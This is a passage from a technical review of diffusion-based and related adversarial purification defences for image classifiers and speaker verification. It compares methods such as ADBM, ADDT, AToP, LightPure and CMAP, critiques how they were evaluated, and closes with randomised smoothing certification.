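$$k_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}-\frac{\bar\alpha_T(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{(1-\bar\alpha_T)\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Since $\bar\alpha_0=1$, the formula also gives $k_0=1$. With $T=100$ and the standard noise schedule, about 26% of the attack is left at step 50.

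The network still estimates the clean image by predicting noise. The estimate equals $x_0$ only if the prediction includes both the Gaussian noise and what is left of the attack. The loss is therefore

$$L_b=\mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\left\|\epsilon+\frac{c_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_a-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^d,t)\right\|^2 .$$

Without an attack, this is the ordinary diffusion loss. The two losses are so similar that Li and colleagues could fine-tune a pretrained model for 30,000 steps, about a tenth of its original training. The fine-tuned model purifies images the same way DiffPure does and works with the same samplers.

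### Noise levels and attacks in training

A diffusion model for synthesis trains on all 1,000 noise levels, while Li and colleagues draw $T$ at random between 100 and 200. DiffPure-style purification never reaches the higher levels, and the extra loss term would have almost no effect there. At $t=T$ its coefficient is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T/(1-\bar\alpha_T)}$, which is about 2.95 for $T=100$, 1.39 for $T=200$ and 0.006 for $T=1{,}000$. At the highest level, the noise hides both the image and the attack, so the model would learn nothing about removing the attack.

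Li and colleagues use the classifier's loss to choose $\epsilon_a$. The diffusion model makes a one-step estimate of the clean image, the classifier labels it, and three steps of PGD adjust $\epsilon_a$ within 8/255 to increase the classification error. The classifier's parameters stay fixed. Maximising $L_b$, as in standard adversarial training, would be more direct, but it would produce changes that the denoiser reconstructs badly, whether or not they affect the label.

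Computing this attack for a randomized purifier would normally require averaging over many draws of the noise. Li and colleagues avoid this by drawing $t$ and $\epsilon$ once for each training step and keeping them fixed while they compute the attack and update the model. The attack then fits the particular noise that the model is learning to remove.

### Gains over DiffPure

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tested both purifiers with exact gradients, using 200 steps of PGD and 20 random runs per gradient. Both purifiers used five DDIM steps. The table also shows the results of leaving out one part of the method for making training attacks.

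| Purifier | l-infinity, limit 8/255 | l1, limit 12 | l2, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| ADBM, attacks made without the classifier | 44.0% | 44.9% | 61.4% |
| ADBM, step $t$ not held fixed | 44.3% | 46.2% | 60.2% |
| ADBM, noise not held fixed | 43.7% | 45.6% | 60.3% |

Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 91.9% for ADBM and 92.5% for DiffPure. Training used only l-infinity attacks, yet robustness to l1 attacks rose just as much, so the purifier specialised less than an adversarially trained classifier usually does. Results varied by about two points between the three runs of each test, so the l2 gain could be due to chance. Leaving out any one part of the attack method removed most of the average gain.

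Robust accuracy under l-infinity attack also rose on datasets other than CIFAR-10, from 39.7% to 47.9% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and from 22.2% to 25.2% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The purifier also helped classifiers it had not trained with. With the purifier in front of a smaller network, average robust accuracy over the three attacks was 52.9%, compared with 53.1% for a version trained with that network and 48.8% for DiffPure.

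ADBM's robustness gain on CIFAR-10 is smaller against two other DiffPure configurations that Li and colleagues tested. With its original 100-step sampler, DiffPure had 45.83% robust accuracy under l-infinity attack, only two points less than ADBM, although it needs 20 times as many denoising steps. Adding more noise can also make DiffPure more robust. With 130 forward steps instead of 100, the five-step version reached 47.85% robust and 89.84% clean accuracy. ADBM matches that robustness with about two points more clean accuracy.

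Li and colleagues purified each attacked image only once when scoring it, so they did not measure how ADBM withstands repeated attempts. They also did not test ADBM against an attacker who knows the noise, the setting in which an ordinary DDIM purifier loses nearly all its robustness.

### What the two theorems assume

Li and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first assumes that the loss $L_b$ is at most $\delta$ and that the purifier uses a single DDIM step. The expected error of the purified image is then bounded by

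$$\mathbb E\|\hat x_0-x_0\|^2\le\frac{T(1-\bar\alpha_T)}{\bar\alpha_T}\,\delta .$$

The factor $T$ appears because the loss averages over all steps, while the one-step purifier uses only the network's prediction at step $T$. For $T=100$ the whole factor is about 11.5. If the loss were zero, purification would restore the original perfectly.

The assumption contains most of the conclusion. The loss has to be small for the attack the purifier faces, even one designed against it after training. In practice the loss cannot reach zero, because several clean images could have produced the same noisy one and even an ideal network cannot determine which did. DiffPure's bound never falls below the size of the attack, but it does not require the model to have learned to remove attacks, so comparing the two bounds reveals little about which purifier is better.

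The second theorem states that ADBM is more likely than DiffPure to turn an attacked image into a non-adversarial one. It assumes infinitely many steps and a reverse process that exactly mirrors the forward one, which would require a perfectly trained network. The proof does not fully establish this claim, because it compares two probabilities that are each known only up to a constant without showing that the constants are equal. The theorem also counts any non-adversarial image as a success, even one of the wrong class. The experiments are therefore the main evidence for ADBM.

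### ADDT and the rank-based mapping

Liu and colleagues, who had found that diffusion purifiers rely mainly on randomness, developed adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT) to improve the removal of attacks. Each training step works as follows:

1. It picks a clean image and a noise level, and starts with a small random perturbation $\delta$.
2. It mixes $\delta$ into the noise, makes a one-step estimate of the clean image, and changes $\delta$ to increase the classifier's error on that estimate. It does this five times, with fresh noise each time.
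3. It updates the diffusion model so that it recovers the clean image from the final mixture.

The main difference from ADBM is in how the perturbation enters the image. A diffusion model is trained to remove Gaussian noise, but the values of an l-infinity attack tend to cluster at plus and minus the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore draw one Gaussian number for each value of $\delta$ and replace the largest value with the largest draw, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. For example, if $\delta=(0.06,-0.02,0.01)$ and the Gaussian draws are −1.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the result is $(0.9,-1.3,0.4)$.

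The mapped perturbation $\epsilon_\delta$ then takes the place of part of the ordinary noise:

$$x_t'=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\epsilon+\lambda_t\,\epsilon_\delta\right).$$

The squares of the two weights in the bracket sum to 1, so the overall noise level stays about the same. The values look Gaussian when taken together, but their arrangement across the image still carries the attack.

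Unlike ADBM, ADDT trains on all noise levels. The weight $\lambda_t$ is $0.03\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$, capped at 0.3, so it is about 0.09 at step 100 and almost zero at step 1,000. Below the cap, the perturbation has a constant size relative to the image, with a standard deviation of about four brightness steps. At high noise levels the training is almost the same as ordinary diffusion training, which may help the model keep its ability to generate images.

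### The price in realism

Liu and colleagues tested each version of a CIFAR-10 model as a purifier and measured the FID of the images it generated from scratch. The robust accuracies below are for 20-step PGD with ten random runs per gradient and perturbation limits of 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2.

| Training of the diffusion model | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l-infinity | Robust accuracy, l2 |
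|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.196 | 85.94% | 47.27% | 69.34% |
| Further training on clean images | 3.500 | 85.25% | 47.27% | 68.26% |
| ADDT | 5.190 | 85.64% | 51.46% | 70.12% |
| ADDT without the mapping | 13.608 | 84.47% | 52.64% | 68.55% |

Further training on clean images raised FID by 0.3 and added no robustness, so most of the rise in FID with ADDT comes from the attacks. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so the loss of realism hardly affected purification. This is plausible because FID here is measured on images generated from pure noise, and a purifier never has to generate images that way.

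Without the mapping, FID was more than four times that of the original model, but l-infinity robustness was slightly higher than with it. The difference was larger in the DDIM version of the purifier, where l-infinity robustness was 50.49% without the mapping and 46.48% with it. The mapping therefore preserves realism and some robustness to l2 attacks, but the purifier's robustness to l-infinity attacks does not come from it. The version without the mapping also used a different scale for the perturbations, which may account for part of the difference in FID.

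Under a stronger attack with 200 steps and 20 runs per gradient, ADDT raised l-infinity robustness from 41.02% to 46.19%. With DiffPure's larger diffusion model, robustness rose from 48.93% to 55.76%. Gains were smaller under a corrected version of AutoAttack, at two to four points, but that attack was weaker against every purifier in the comparison.

On ImageNet, the gain nearly disappeared. Robust accuracy under the stronger attack rose from 35.31% to 35.83% after ADDT, or about five images out of 1,024. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger images may require a larger model and more data. Their ImageNet model had trained for only 12 epochs before ADDT and 8 with it, so this was not a full test of the method at that scale.

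The choice of diffusion model mattered more than ADDT in some comparisons. Replacing the original CIFAR-10 model with EDM, the type of model that NADD uses, raised robust accuracy from 47.27% to 62.50% under the 20-step attack, without adversarial training. ADDT then added four points. The EDM purifier also used more noise, so the better model may not explain the whole gain.

#### Robustness when the attacker knows the noise

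All these tests used exact gradients. When Liu and colleagues tested attackers who knew all the random draws, robust accuracy was significantly higher with ADDT than without it, most noticeably when the purifier took few denoising steps. They did not score repeated purifications.

This is the best evidence that training on attacked images changes how a purifier works. Randomness gives no protection against an attacker who knows every random draw, so the improvement must come from how the model processes the attack. Liu and colleagues also found that the loss changed more smoothly around the images after ADDT. The training should therefore remain useful even if an attacker can predict the noise.

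### Adversarial training for generation

Liu and colleagues also trained the denoiser on attacks that increased its squared error instead of the classifier's loss. Robust accuracy under l-infinity attack was then 46.97% for DDPM and 40.92% for DDIM, slightly lower than without any extra training. Training on attacks that increased the classifier's loss gave 51.46% and 47.85%. ADBM also lost most of its gain when trained without the classifier. In both methods the denoiser still learns to restore pixels, but it has to be trained on changes that affect the predicted label.

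Adversarial training of a diffusion model can also have the opposite purpose, to improve the images it generates. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) points out that the usual formula for adversarial training does not apply directly, because a diffusion model solves a regression problem and has no labels to get wrong. It uses a more general form,

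$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_x\left[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\eta_0}\ell_\theta(x+\delta)\right],$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the model's own training loss and $\eta_0$ limits the size of the change.

Such training could help generation, where the model's small errors at one step become part of its input at the next. But nothing in it favours changes that matter to a classifier. The experiments with ADBM and ADDT suggest that a model trained this way would purify little better than an ordinary one, although neither group tested a model trained specifically for generation.

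### A classification loss for the purifier

In ADBM and ADDT, the classifier helps only to create the training attacks. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, also use its loss to train the purifier. They add a classification term to the purifier's original loss,

$$L=L_{\text{org}}(x',\theta_g)+\lambda\,L_{\text{cls}}(x',y,\theta_g,\theta_f),$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image, $\theta_g$ the purifier's parameters and $\theta_f$ those of the classifier, which stay fixed. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, and a fast single-step attack produces the training examples.

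Lin and colleagues test AToP with two purifiers, a GAN and an autoencoder that fill in missing parts of an image. The main version of AToP adds Gaussian noise to the image and hides a quarter of it in small random patches, and the purifier then rebuilds the image. They intend the noise and masking to destroy attacks of any kind, so that the purifier does not specialise in the attacks used in training.

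The classification term is needed partly because one part of the original loss, as written in the paper's formula for the GAN, compares the output with the attacked image. This encourages the purifier to reproduce the attack. Lin and colleagues accept that some of the attack may return, provided that the classifier still gives the right label. AToP thus trains the purifier directly for correct classification, which is the purpose of purification. The risk is that the purifier learns to produce patterns that suit one particular classifier instead of restoring the image.

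Lin and colleagues first tried the method on a diffusion model. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning the model on them took 144 minutes, compared with 62 seconds for the GAN, because the method runs the classifier on fully purified images. ADBM and ADDT avoid this delay by running the classifier on a one-step estimate instead.

On CIFAR-10, AToP raised the GAN purifier's robust accuracy under AutoAttack (l-infinity limit of 8/255) from 59.57% to 72.85%, with a clean accuracy of 90.62%. It raised the autoencoder's robust accuracy from 44.73% to 59.18%. Lin and colleagues compare the 72.85% with DiffPure's original 70.64%, but stronger attacks later reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to below 50%.

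AToP's own figure may also be too high. Liu and colleagues found that the version of AutoAttack designed for random defences wrongly accepts an attacked image as soon as it causes one mistake, even by chance. Correcting this error lowered the measured accuracy of one DDPM purifier from 57.81% to 46.88%. Lin and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using PGD with gradients averaged over 20 runs and an l2 limit of 1. In that test, AToP raised robust accuracy from 63.09% to 68.75%, a much smaller gain.

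The paper's additional tests against l-infinity attacks used BPDA. Accuracies were around 84%, higher than under AutoAttack, but these tests used a different classifier. The paper does not report a test described as using exact gradients, or one that purifies each attacked image repeatedly. Exact gradients should be much easier to compute here than for DiffPure, because the GAN rebuilds the image in one pass.

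### Opposite adversarial paths

A purifier can also aim beyond the clean image. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* starts from the idea that an image close to its original may still carry enough of the attack to change the label. It therefore trains a purifier to move the image further into its own class. To create the target, it reverses the usual attack and takes $K$ steps from the clean image that lower the classifier's loss:

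$$x^k=\Pi\left(x^{k-1}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{k-1},y)\right),\qquad x^0=x .$$

The purifier then learns to turn the attacked image into $x^K$ instead of $x$.

When the experimenters used the true label to move images, five steps raised the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier under attack from 0.18% to 96.78%. A real purifier doesn't have the label and has to guess the right direction from the attacked image. With a trained purifier called DISCO, robust accuracy under BPDA rose from 47.37% to 56.34% with one step, 59.94% with three and 52.31% with seven. The full method uses one step because the experimenters found that larger targets were generally harder to learn.

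The method combines this purifier with diffusion without changing the diffusion model. Each denoising step also moves the current image 0.25% of the way towards the purifier's output. If that output stayed the same and nothing else moved the image, 100 steps would cover about 22% of the distance. The guidance resembles GDMP's, but it moves the image towards an estimate of a safer image instead of the attacked input.

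A further version runs two denoising paths and exchanges colours between them, partly to make attacks require more computation. Under PGD with gradients averaged over random runs, it kept 53.12% robust accuracy, compared with 46.88% for DiffPure. Both figures are multiples of 1/64, so if the test used 64 images, the difference is only four images. An attack took about 22,700 seconds per image instead of 3,600. This may deter some attackers, but it does not mean fewer adversarial examples exist.

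Under DiffAttack, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, the gap was much larger, at 93.75% against 46.88%. According to the paper, DiffAttack follows only one of the two paths, so the high score mostly reflects an attack that does not fit the defence. Under BPDA, the two purifiers were nearly equal, at 81.25% and 80.92%. The paper also acknowledges that its approximate gradients may overestimate robustness, and it does not report scores for repeated purification.

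## Fast purifiers, latent-space purifiers and purifiers for other kinds of input

A purifier can drop nearly all of the denoising steps that a diffusion model needs to generate images from scratch, which makes it much faster with little loss of accuracy. It still needs random noise added to its input, and it must be trained not to simply copy the attacked image. Purifying in a latent space, or purifying another kind of input such as speech, changes what the attacker can exploit and which details the purifier has to preserve.

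### Why one denoising step can be enough

Li and colleagues added the usual 100 steps of noise to CIFAR-10 images and varied the number of steps DiffPure took to remove it. They tested DDPM and DDIM, which adds no fresh noise during removal. Robust accuracy is measured under l-infinity attacks with a limit of 8/255. The second column gives the standard deviation of the noise added in the last step, calculated from the DDPM formula and expressed in brightness levels out of 255.

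| Denoising steps | Noise added in last DDPM step | Clean accuracy, DDPM | Robust accuracy, DDPM | Clean accuracy, DDIM | Robust accuracy, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 90.49% | 45.83% | 93.50% | 41.21% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 84.77% | 41.02% | 92.18% | 41.02% |
| 5 | 9.7 | 68.75% | 31.25% | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 2 | 22 | 29.10% | not reported | 91.79% | 41.02% |
| 1 | 41 | 17.58% | not reported | 91.80% | 41.41% |

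DDPM fails with few steps because of the noise it adds. If one step replaces 100 steps, its $\beta_t$ must equal $1-\bar\alpha_{100}=0.103$. The formula then removes the predicted noise and adds new noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.103}=0.321$, so the image is as noisy as before. This assumes that the sampler also adds noise in its last step, which is consistent with the steady fall in clean accuracy.

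A single DDIM step returns the one-step estimate $\hat x_0$, which approximates the posterior mean, the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. At step 100 the image still has about 95% of its original contrast, so these clean images mostly show the same object and differ in fine detail. Their average is a slightly soft picture of that object, which the classifier can usually still label correctly. A single step would be useless for synthesis, because the average of all images compatible with pure noise is a featureless blur.

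DDIM's robust accuracy stays between 41% and 42% regardless of the number of steps. DDPM does about four points better with 100 steps, probably because of its extra randomness. Purifiers trained on attacked images also need few steps. When ADBM, one such purifier, used one DDIM step instead of five, its robust accuracy averaged over l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks fell only from 53.5% to 52.8%.

Fewer steps also make a purifier easier to test. The attack that needs 400,000 network evaluations per image against the 100-step version needs only 4,000 against the one-step version. Li and colleagues argue that defenders should not rely on long denoising to increase the computation an attack needs, since an attacker with enough computing power can still run it.

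Even one step takes a lot of computation, because purifiers use networks designed for generation. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the diffusion network had 104 million parameters and needed 18 billion operations per evaluation, compared with 39 billion for the classifier. One denoising step adds 46% to the computation needed to classify an image, and 100 steps take 46 times as much computation as the classifier. It seems plausible that a much smaller network would be enough, since a purifier doesn't have to generate an image from pure noise, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

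### LightPure

Small devices such as drones and robots have to classify images quickly on limited hardware. *LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) replaces the repeated denoising of a diffusion purifier with a GAN generator that cleans the image in one pass.

In their first design, the generator learned to restore a clean image after a single addition of noise. It mostly learned to reproduce its input, which keeps clean accuracy high but also preserves the attack. They therefore add noise twice during training:

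$$x_1=\sqrt{1-\beta_1}\,x_0+\sqrt{\beta_1}\,\epsilon,\qquad x_2=\sqrt{1-\beta_2}\,x_1+\sqrt{\beta_2}\,\epsilon',$$

with $\beta_1=0.0167$ and $\beta_2=0.0331$. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The generator receives $x_2$ and a random code and produces an estimate $x_0'$ of the clean image.
2. The method adds noise to $x_0'$ to make $x_1'$, an imitation of the lightly noised image $x_1$.
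3. The discriminator sees either $x_1$ or $x_1'$, together with $x_2$, and tries to tell which is real.
4. The generator learns to fool the discriminator and to keep $x_1'$ structurally similar to $x_1$, as measured by SSIM.

The training loss never compares the generator's output directly with the clean image, so it rewards copying fine detail less. To purify an image, LightPure treats it as if it were $x_1$, adds one step of noise and runs the generator once. Khalili and colleagues report that training with a single noise step reduced robustness by more than 50%.

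LightPure adds less noise than DiffPure. If it uses $\beta_2$ at test time and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.32 for DiffPure at step 100. The generator therefore has to remove more of the attack, although its training images contained only random noise.

On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded systems, LightPure took about 200 milliseconds per image. It was up to ten times as fast as DiffPure and more than twice as fast as a purifier based on Defense-GAN. Five images a second may be enough for some robots but seems slow for a moving car.

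Khalili and colleagues compared LightPure with DiffPure at 10, 20 and 30 steps, but left out the most obvious comparison, DiffPure with a single DDIM step, which also needs only one network evaluation. Their DiffPure network had 35.7 million parameters and LightPure's generator has 45.6 million, so one-step DiffPure might have been about as fast. It would also have needed no new training, whereas LightPure needs a new generator for each dataset and a search for the right noise level and SSIM weight. The experiments therefore show the value of purifying in one pass, but not that a GAN is the best way to do it.

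LightPure lowered clean accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on a set of German traffic signs. Its robust accuracy averaged more than 80% in a grey-box test, where the attacker knew the system's design but built the attack on a different classifier. Khalili and colleagues consider this the most realistic setting, because a white-box attacker would need access to the device's internal values.

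However, purifiers generally do well against attackers with limited knowledge. In tests by Li and colleagues, five-step DiffPure kept at least 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three query-only attacks and one attack transferred from the undefended classifier. Its accuracy under a white-box attack was less than half as high. A high grey-box score is therefore weak evidence of how LightPure compares with other purifiers against a well-informed attacker.

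Khalili and colleagues also ran white-box attacks with full gradients and report that LightPure was the most robust purifier they tested. They used the version of AutoAttack for random defences, with 20 runs per gradient. Li and colleagues found this kind of attack much weaker than PGD against DiffPure, even with full gradients. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 62.70% under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD. LightPure's white-box results may therefore be too high.

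### Pixels and compressed codes

Many modern image generators run the diffusion process on a compressed code instead of pixels. An encoder network turns the image into the code, the diffusion model works on the code, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. This saves computation because the code is much smaller than the image.

The encoder is a new weak point in a latent-space purifier. It is an ordinary neural network that processes the attacked image before any noise covers the attack. An attacker who knows the encoder can look for a small pixel change that causes a large change in the latent code. A noise level that would have covered the pixel change may then be too low to cover the latent change. Adding noise to the pixels before encoding would partly avoid the problem, but the encoder would then have to handle noisy images.

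Compression alone gives little protection, since the autoencoder that Nie and colleagues tested on face images had no robust accuracy. It added no diffusion noise to the latent code, though, so the result does not show how a complete latent diffusion purifier would perform.

Khalili and colleagues prefer to purify images in pixel space because the attacker alters the pixels. They argue that encoding an image can obscure details needed to remove the perturbation and can shift the classifier's decision boundaries. They report a latency of about 300 milliseconds for a latent diffusion model, compared with 200 for LightPure, so working in latent space was no faster here. They don't report robust accuracy for the latent model, so their claim about robustness remains untested.

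### Consistency models and CMAP

"Latent space" can also mean the space of random starting points from which a generator makes its images. CMAP, a purifier that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, introduced, searches this space and has no encoder to attack. (This is a different team from the one behind COUP.)

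CMAP uses a consistency model, a one-step relative of a diffusion model. Deterministic denoising traces a path from each noisy image to one clean image. A consistency model $f_\theta$ learns to jump from any point on the path directly to its end, so that

$$f_\theta(x_t,t)=f_\theta(x_{t'},t')$$

for any two points on the same path. Consistency distillation trains it with the help of an existing diffusion model. The diffusion model moves a noisy image one small step along its path, and the new network learns to give the same output before and after the step. At the lowest noise level the network must return its input, so agreement between neighbouring points gradually ties the whole path to its clean end.

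A consistency model could purify a noised image in one evaluation, as DDIM can, and would return a sharper picture. The extra sharpness has little room to help on CIFAR-10, where DDIM's softer estimate lowers clean accuracy by less than two points. CMAP uses the model differently, much as Defense-GAN uses its generator:

1. It draws several random starting vectors $z_1,\dots,z_K$.
2. It generates an image from each and adjusts the vectors to make the images resemble the input, in both pixel values and SSIM.
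3. A penalty keeps the mean and spread of the vectors close to those of the noise that the model expects.
4. After 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 or 300 on ImageNet-100, the classifier labels all the generated images and the most common label wins.

The one-step generator makes this search practical, but each round still requires a forward and backward pass for every vector, so CMAP is much slower than a purifier that runs its network once.

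Zhang and colleagues found that too many rounds make the generated images reproduce the attack, a problem Defense-GAN also had. The penalty is meant to prevent this. One likely reason it helps is that deterministic denoising links each image to one starting vector. If every generated image matched the input exactly, the vectors would all be nearly the same. By keeping the vectors apart, the penalty keeps the images slightly different from the input and from one another.

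The starting vectors also react more strongly to some changes than to others. Suppose that clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_x$ in some direction and that noise is added up to a standard deviation of $T$. The denoising path then has an exact solution, and an attack $\epsilon_a$ in that direction moves the starting vector by

$$\epsilon_a\sqrt{1+T^2/\sigma_x^2}\approx T\,\frac{\epsilon_a}{\sigma_x}.$$

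Relative to noise of size $T$, the shift is $\epsilon_a/\sigma_x$, so it is larger where real images vary less. A penalty on unusual vectors can therefore discourage unnatural patterns, but an attack that resembles natural variation would produce a vector that is hardly unusual. Zhang and colleagues prove a related theorem for Gaussian data. Their formula includes a random term that a deterministic path would not produce, but it also implies that clean and attacked images have different starting vectors.

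The CMAP paper also shows that making the generated images closer to the input lowers an upper bound on the generated images' distance from the clean original. The bound contains a constant that depends on the size of the attack, so it would also hold for a purifier that returned the attacked image unchanged, and therefore doesn't show that CMAP removes any of the attack.

#### How strong the evidence for CMAP is

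The comparison below uses CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues tested DiffBIR, a diffusion-based method for restoring photographs with unknown damage, as a purifier.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffBIR | 94.20% | 23.44% | 20.10% |
| DiffPure | 90.27% | 48.27% | 64.93% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.40% | 55.87% | 70.40% |
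| CMAP | 88.73% | 74.60% | 78.67% |

DiffBIR has the highest clean accuracy and by far the lowest robust accuracy. A model can evidently restore ordinary damage well and still be a poor purifier. DiffBIR's clean accuracy may be high because its output stays close to the input.

CMAP's lead over the other purifiers is harder to interpret. The attacks used surrogate gradients computed through a denoising process that starts from a moderate noise level. These gradients suit DiffPure, which works in a similar way. CMAP instead runs a search and never denoises the attacked image, so the gradients do not measure how the search result changes with the input.

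Zhang and colleagues treat this difficulty as an advantage, because ordinary gradient attacks cannot easily differentiate through the search. Samangouei and colleagues made a similar argument for Defense-GAN before a better attack reduced its accuracy. An attacker could in principle use checkpointing to differentiate through all 200 rounds. This would require second derivatives, as with energy-based purifiers, because each round contains a gradient of the generator.

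The paper does include an attack designed for CMAP. It starts from vectors that reproduce a clean image and adjusts them until the generated image, once projected back inside the permitted limit, fools the classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that CMAP remained robust. However, the attack's objective uses the classifier's response to the image before purification, so it does not directly optimise for misclassification after purification.

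CMAP also has no clear lead under other attacks. With an l2 limit of 0.5, it scored 84.00% under PGD with EOT, compared with 84.80% for Lee and Kim's purifier. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it had the highest robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier, at 39.87% compared with 33.40% for Lee and Kim's purifier. But its clean accuracy was 61.93%, compared with 78.62% for the classifier alone.

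### Purifying speech

Speaker verification systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person. An attacker can add a faint signal to a recording so that the system accepts an impostor. The usual measure of accuracy is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. A lower EER is better, and random guessing gives 50%.

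AudioPure applies DiffPure's method to sound. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AudioPure needs its denoising stage. Their attack raised an undefended system's equal error rate (EER) from 1.25% to 69.35%. Purifying the attacked recordings with the smallest amount of noise reduced EER to 3.85% with denoising and 4.05% without it. Skipping denoising also made the purifier about 11 times as fast. Scaling the signal without adding noise left EER at 69.35%, so nearly all of the protection came from the noise.

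They therefore replaced the denoiser with a network that learns which noise to add. The network combines a learned pattern with random noise and trains on clean and attacked recordings so that the verification system still recognises the speaker in both. In PnP-Diff, the main version, this noise replaces the Gaussian noise in the first stage of diffusion. Another version adds a denoiser trained to remove the learned noise.

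Bai and colleagues first ran the attack without using any information about the defences, then repeated it with gradients computed through each purifier. The table also gives two measures of the purified recordings from the first attack. PESQ estimates how good the speech sounds (higher is better), and the word error rate measures how much an automatic transcript of the purified recording differs from that of the clean recording.

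| Defence | EER, no attack | EER, first attack | EER, adaptive attack | PESQ | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – | 3.78 | 4.69% |
| Plain noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% | 1.44 | 8.49% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% | 1.44 | 8.64% |
| PnP-Diff | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% | 1.61 | 6.15% |
| PnP-Diff with its own denoiser | 2.35% | 5.45% | 20.60% | 3.59 | 5.80% |

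Plain noise did as well as AudioPure under the first attack but far worse under the adaptive one, so the claim that noise provides most of the robustness holds only against an attacker who ignores the defence. A simpler version of the learned noise, added at full strength, did even worse under adaptive attack, with an EER of 53.30%.

It is less clear that AudioPure's denoiser removes the attack. Its output scores almost the same as speech with plain noise on both quality measures, so the denoiser seems to change very little. It may instead make useful gradients harder to find. The description of the adaptive attack mentions no averaging over random runs, and a stronger attack might narrow the gap between the two defences.

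Adding a denoiser to PnP-Diff made the speech sound much better but nearly doubled the equal error rate (EER) under adaptive attack. This resembles the loss of robustness in image purifiers that stay close to their input. The denoiser restores detail that the noise covered, and some of that detail may help the attacker.

#### Tasks that need more than a label

A purifier that protects one task may damage another that uses the same input. Speaker verification relies only on the character of a voice, so it can still work when purification has made some words too unclear to transcribe. The version of PnP that adds noise at full strength kept the equal error rate for speaker verification at 6.70% under the first attack, but the word error rate rose to 23.69%.

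Purified speech can sound better but be transcribed less accurately. On 1,000 clean recordings of people reading aloud, PnP-Diff with its denoiser had a speech-quality score (PESQ) of 3.27 and a word error rate of 4.83%. AudioPure had a PESQ of only 1.30 but a lower word error rate of 3.20%. The denoiser may have produced clear speech that differed slightly from what the speaker said.

The same concern applies to models that describe images or answer questions about them. In one of DiffPure's outputs, an aeroplane has lost a wing during purification. A classifier can still recognise the aeroplane, but a model describing it may get it wrong. Clean classification accuracy therefore understates how much a purifier can harm such a model, and the noise level that works best for classification may be too high for it.

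## Certified robustness from denoising

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and better attacks have repeatedly lowered it for diffusion purifiers. Randomised smoothing provides a lower bound. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes a majority vote, and uses the winning label's share of the votes to calculate a distance within which no attack can change the prediction. This works only if the classifier recognises images under heavy Gaussian noise, which diffusion models learn to remove.

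### From votes to a certified radius

Smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\delta)=c\big),\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Suppose that the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ then returns the same label for every image within an l2 distance of

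$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Taking $p_B=1-p_A$, the worst case, simplifies this to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

For example, suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.5$, and $f$ labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "cat" is at least about 90%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, the certified radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$.

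In the proof, an attack $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy of the image by the same amount. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original copies "cat", the one that labels the fewest shifted copies "cat" has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. This worst-case classifier labels a fraction $\Phi(1.28-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$ of the shifted copies "cat", which falls to one half at a distance of 0.64 when $\sigma=0.5$. Every other classifier that meets the 90% condition keeps "cat" in the majority at least that far.

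The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which may be random, include a purifier, or be a diffusion model that classifies images itself. It also needs no gradients, so the disputes over how to attack purifiers do not affect it.

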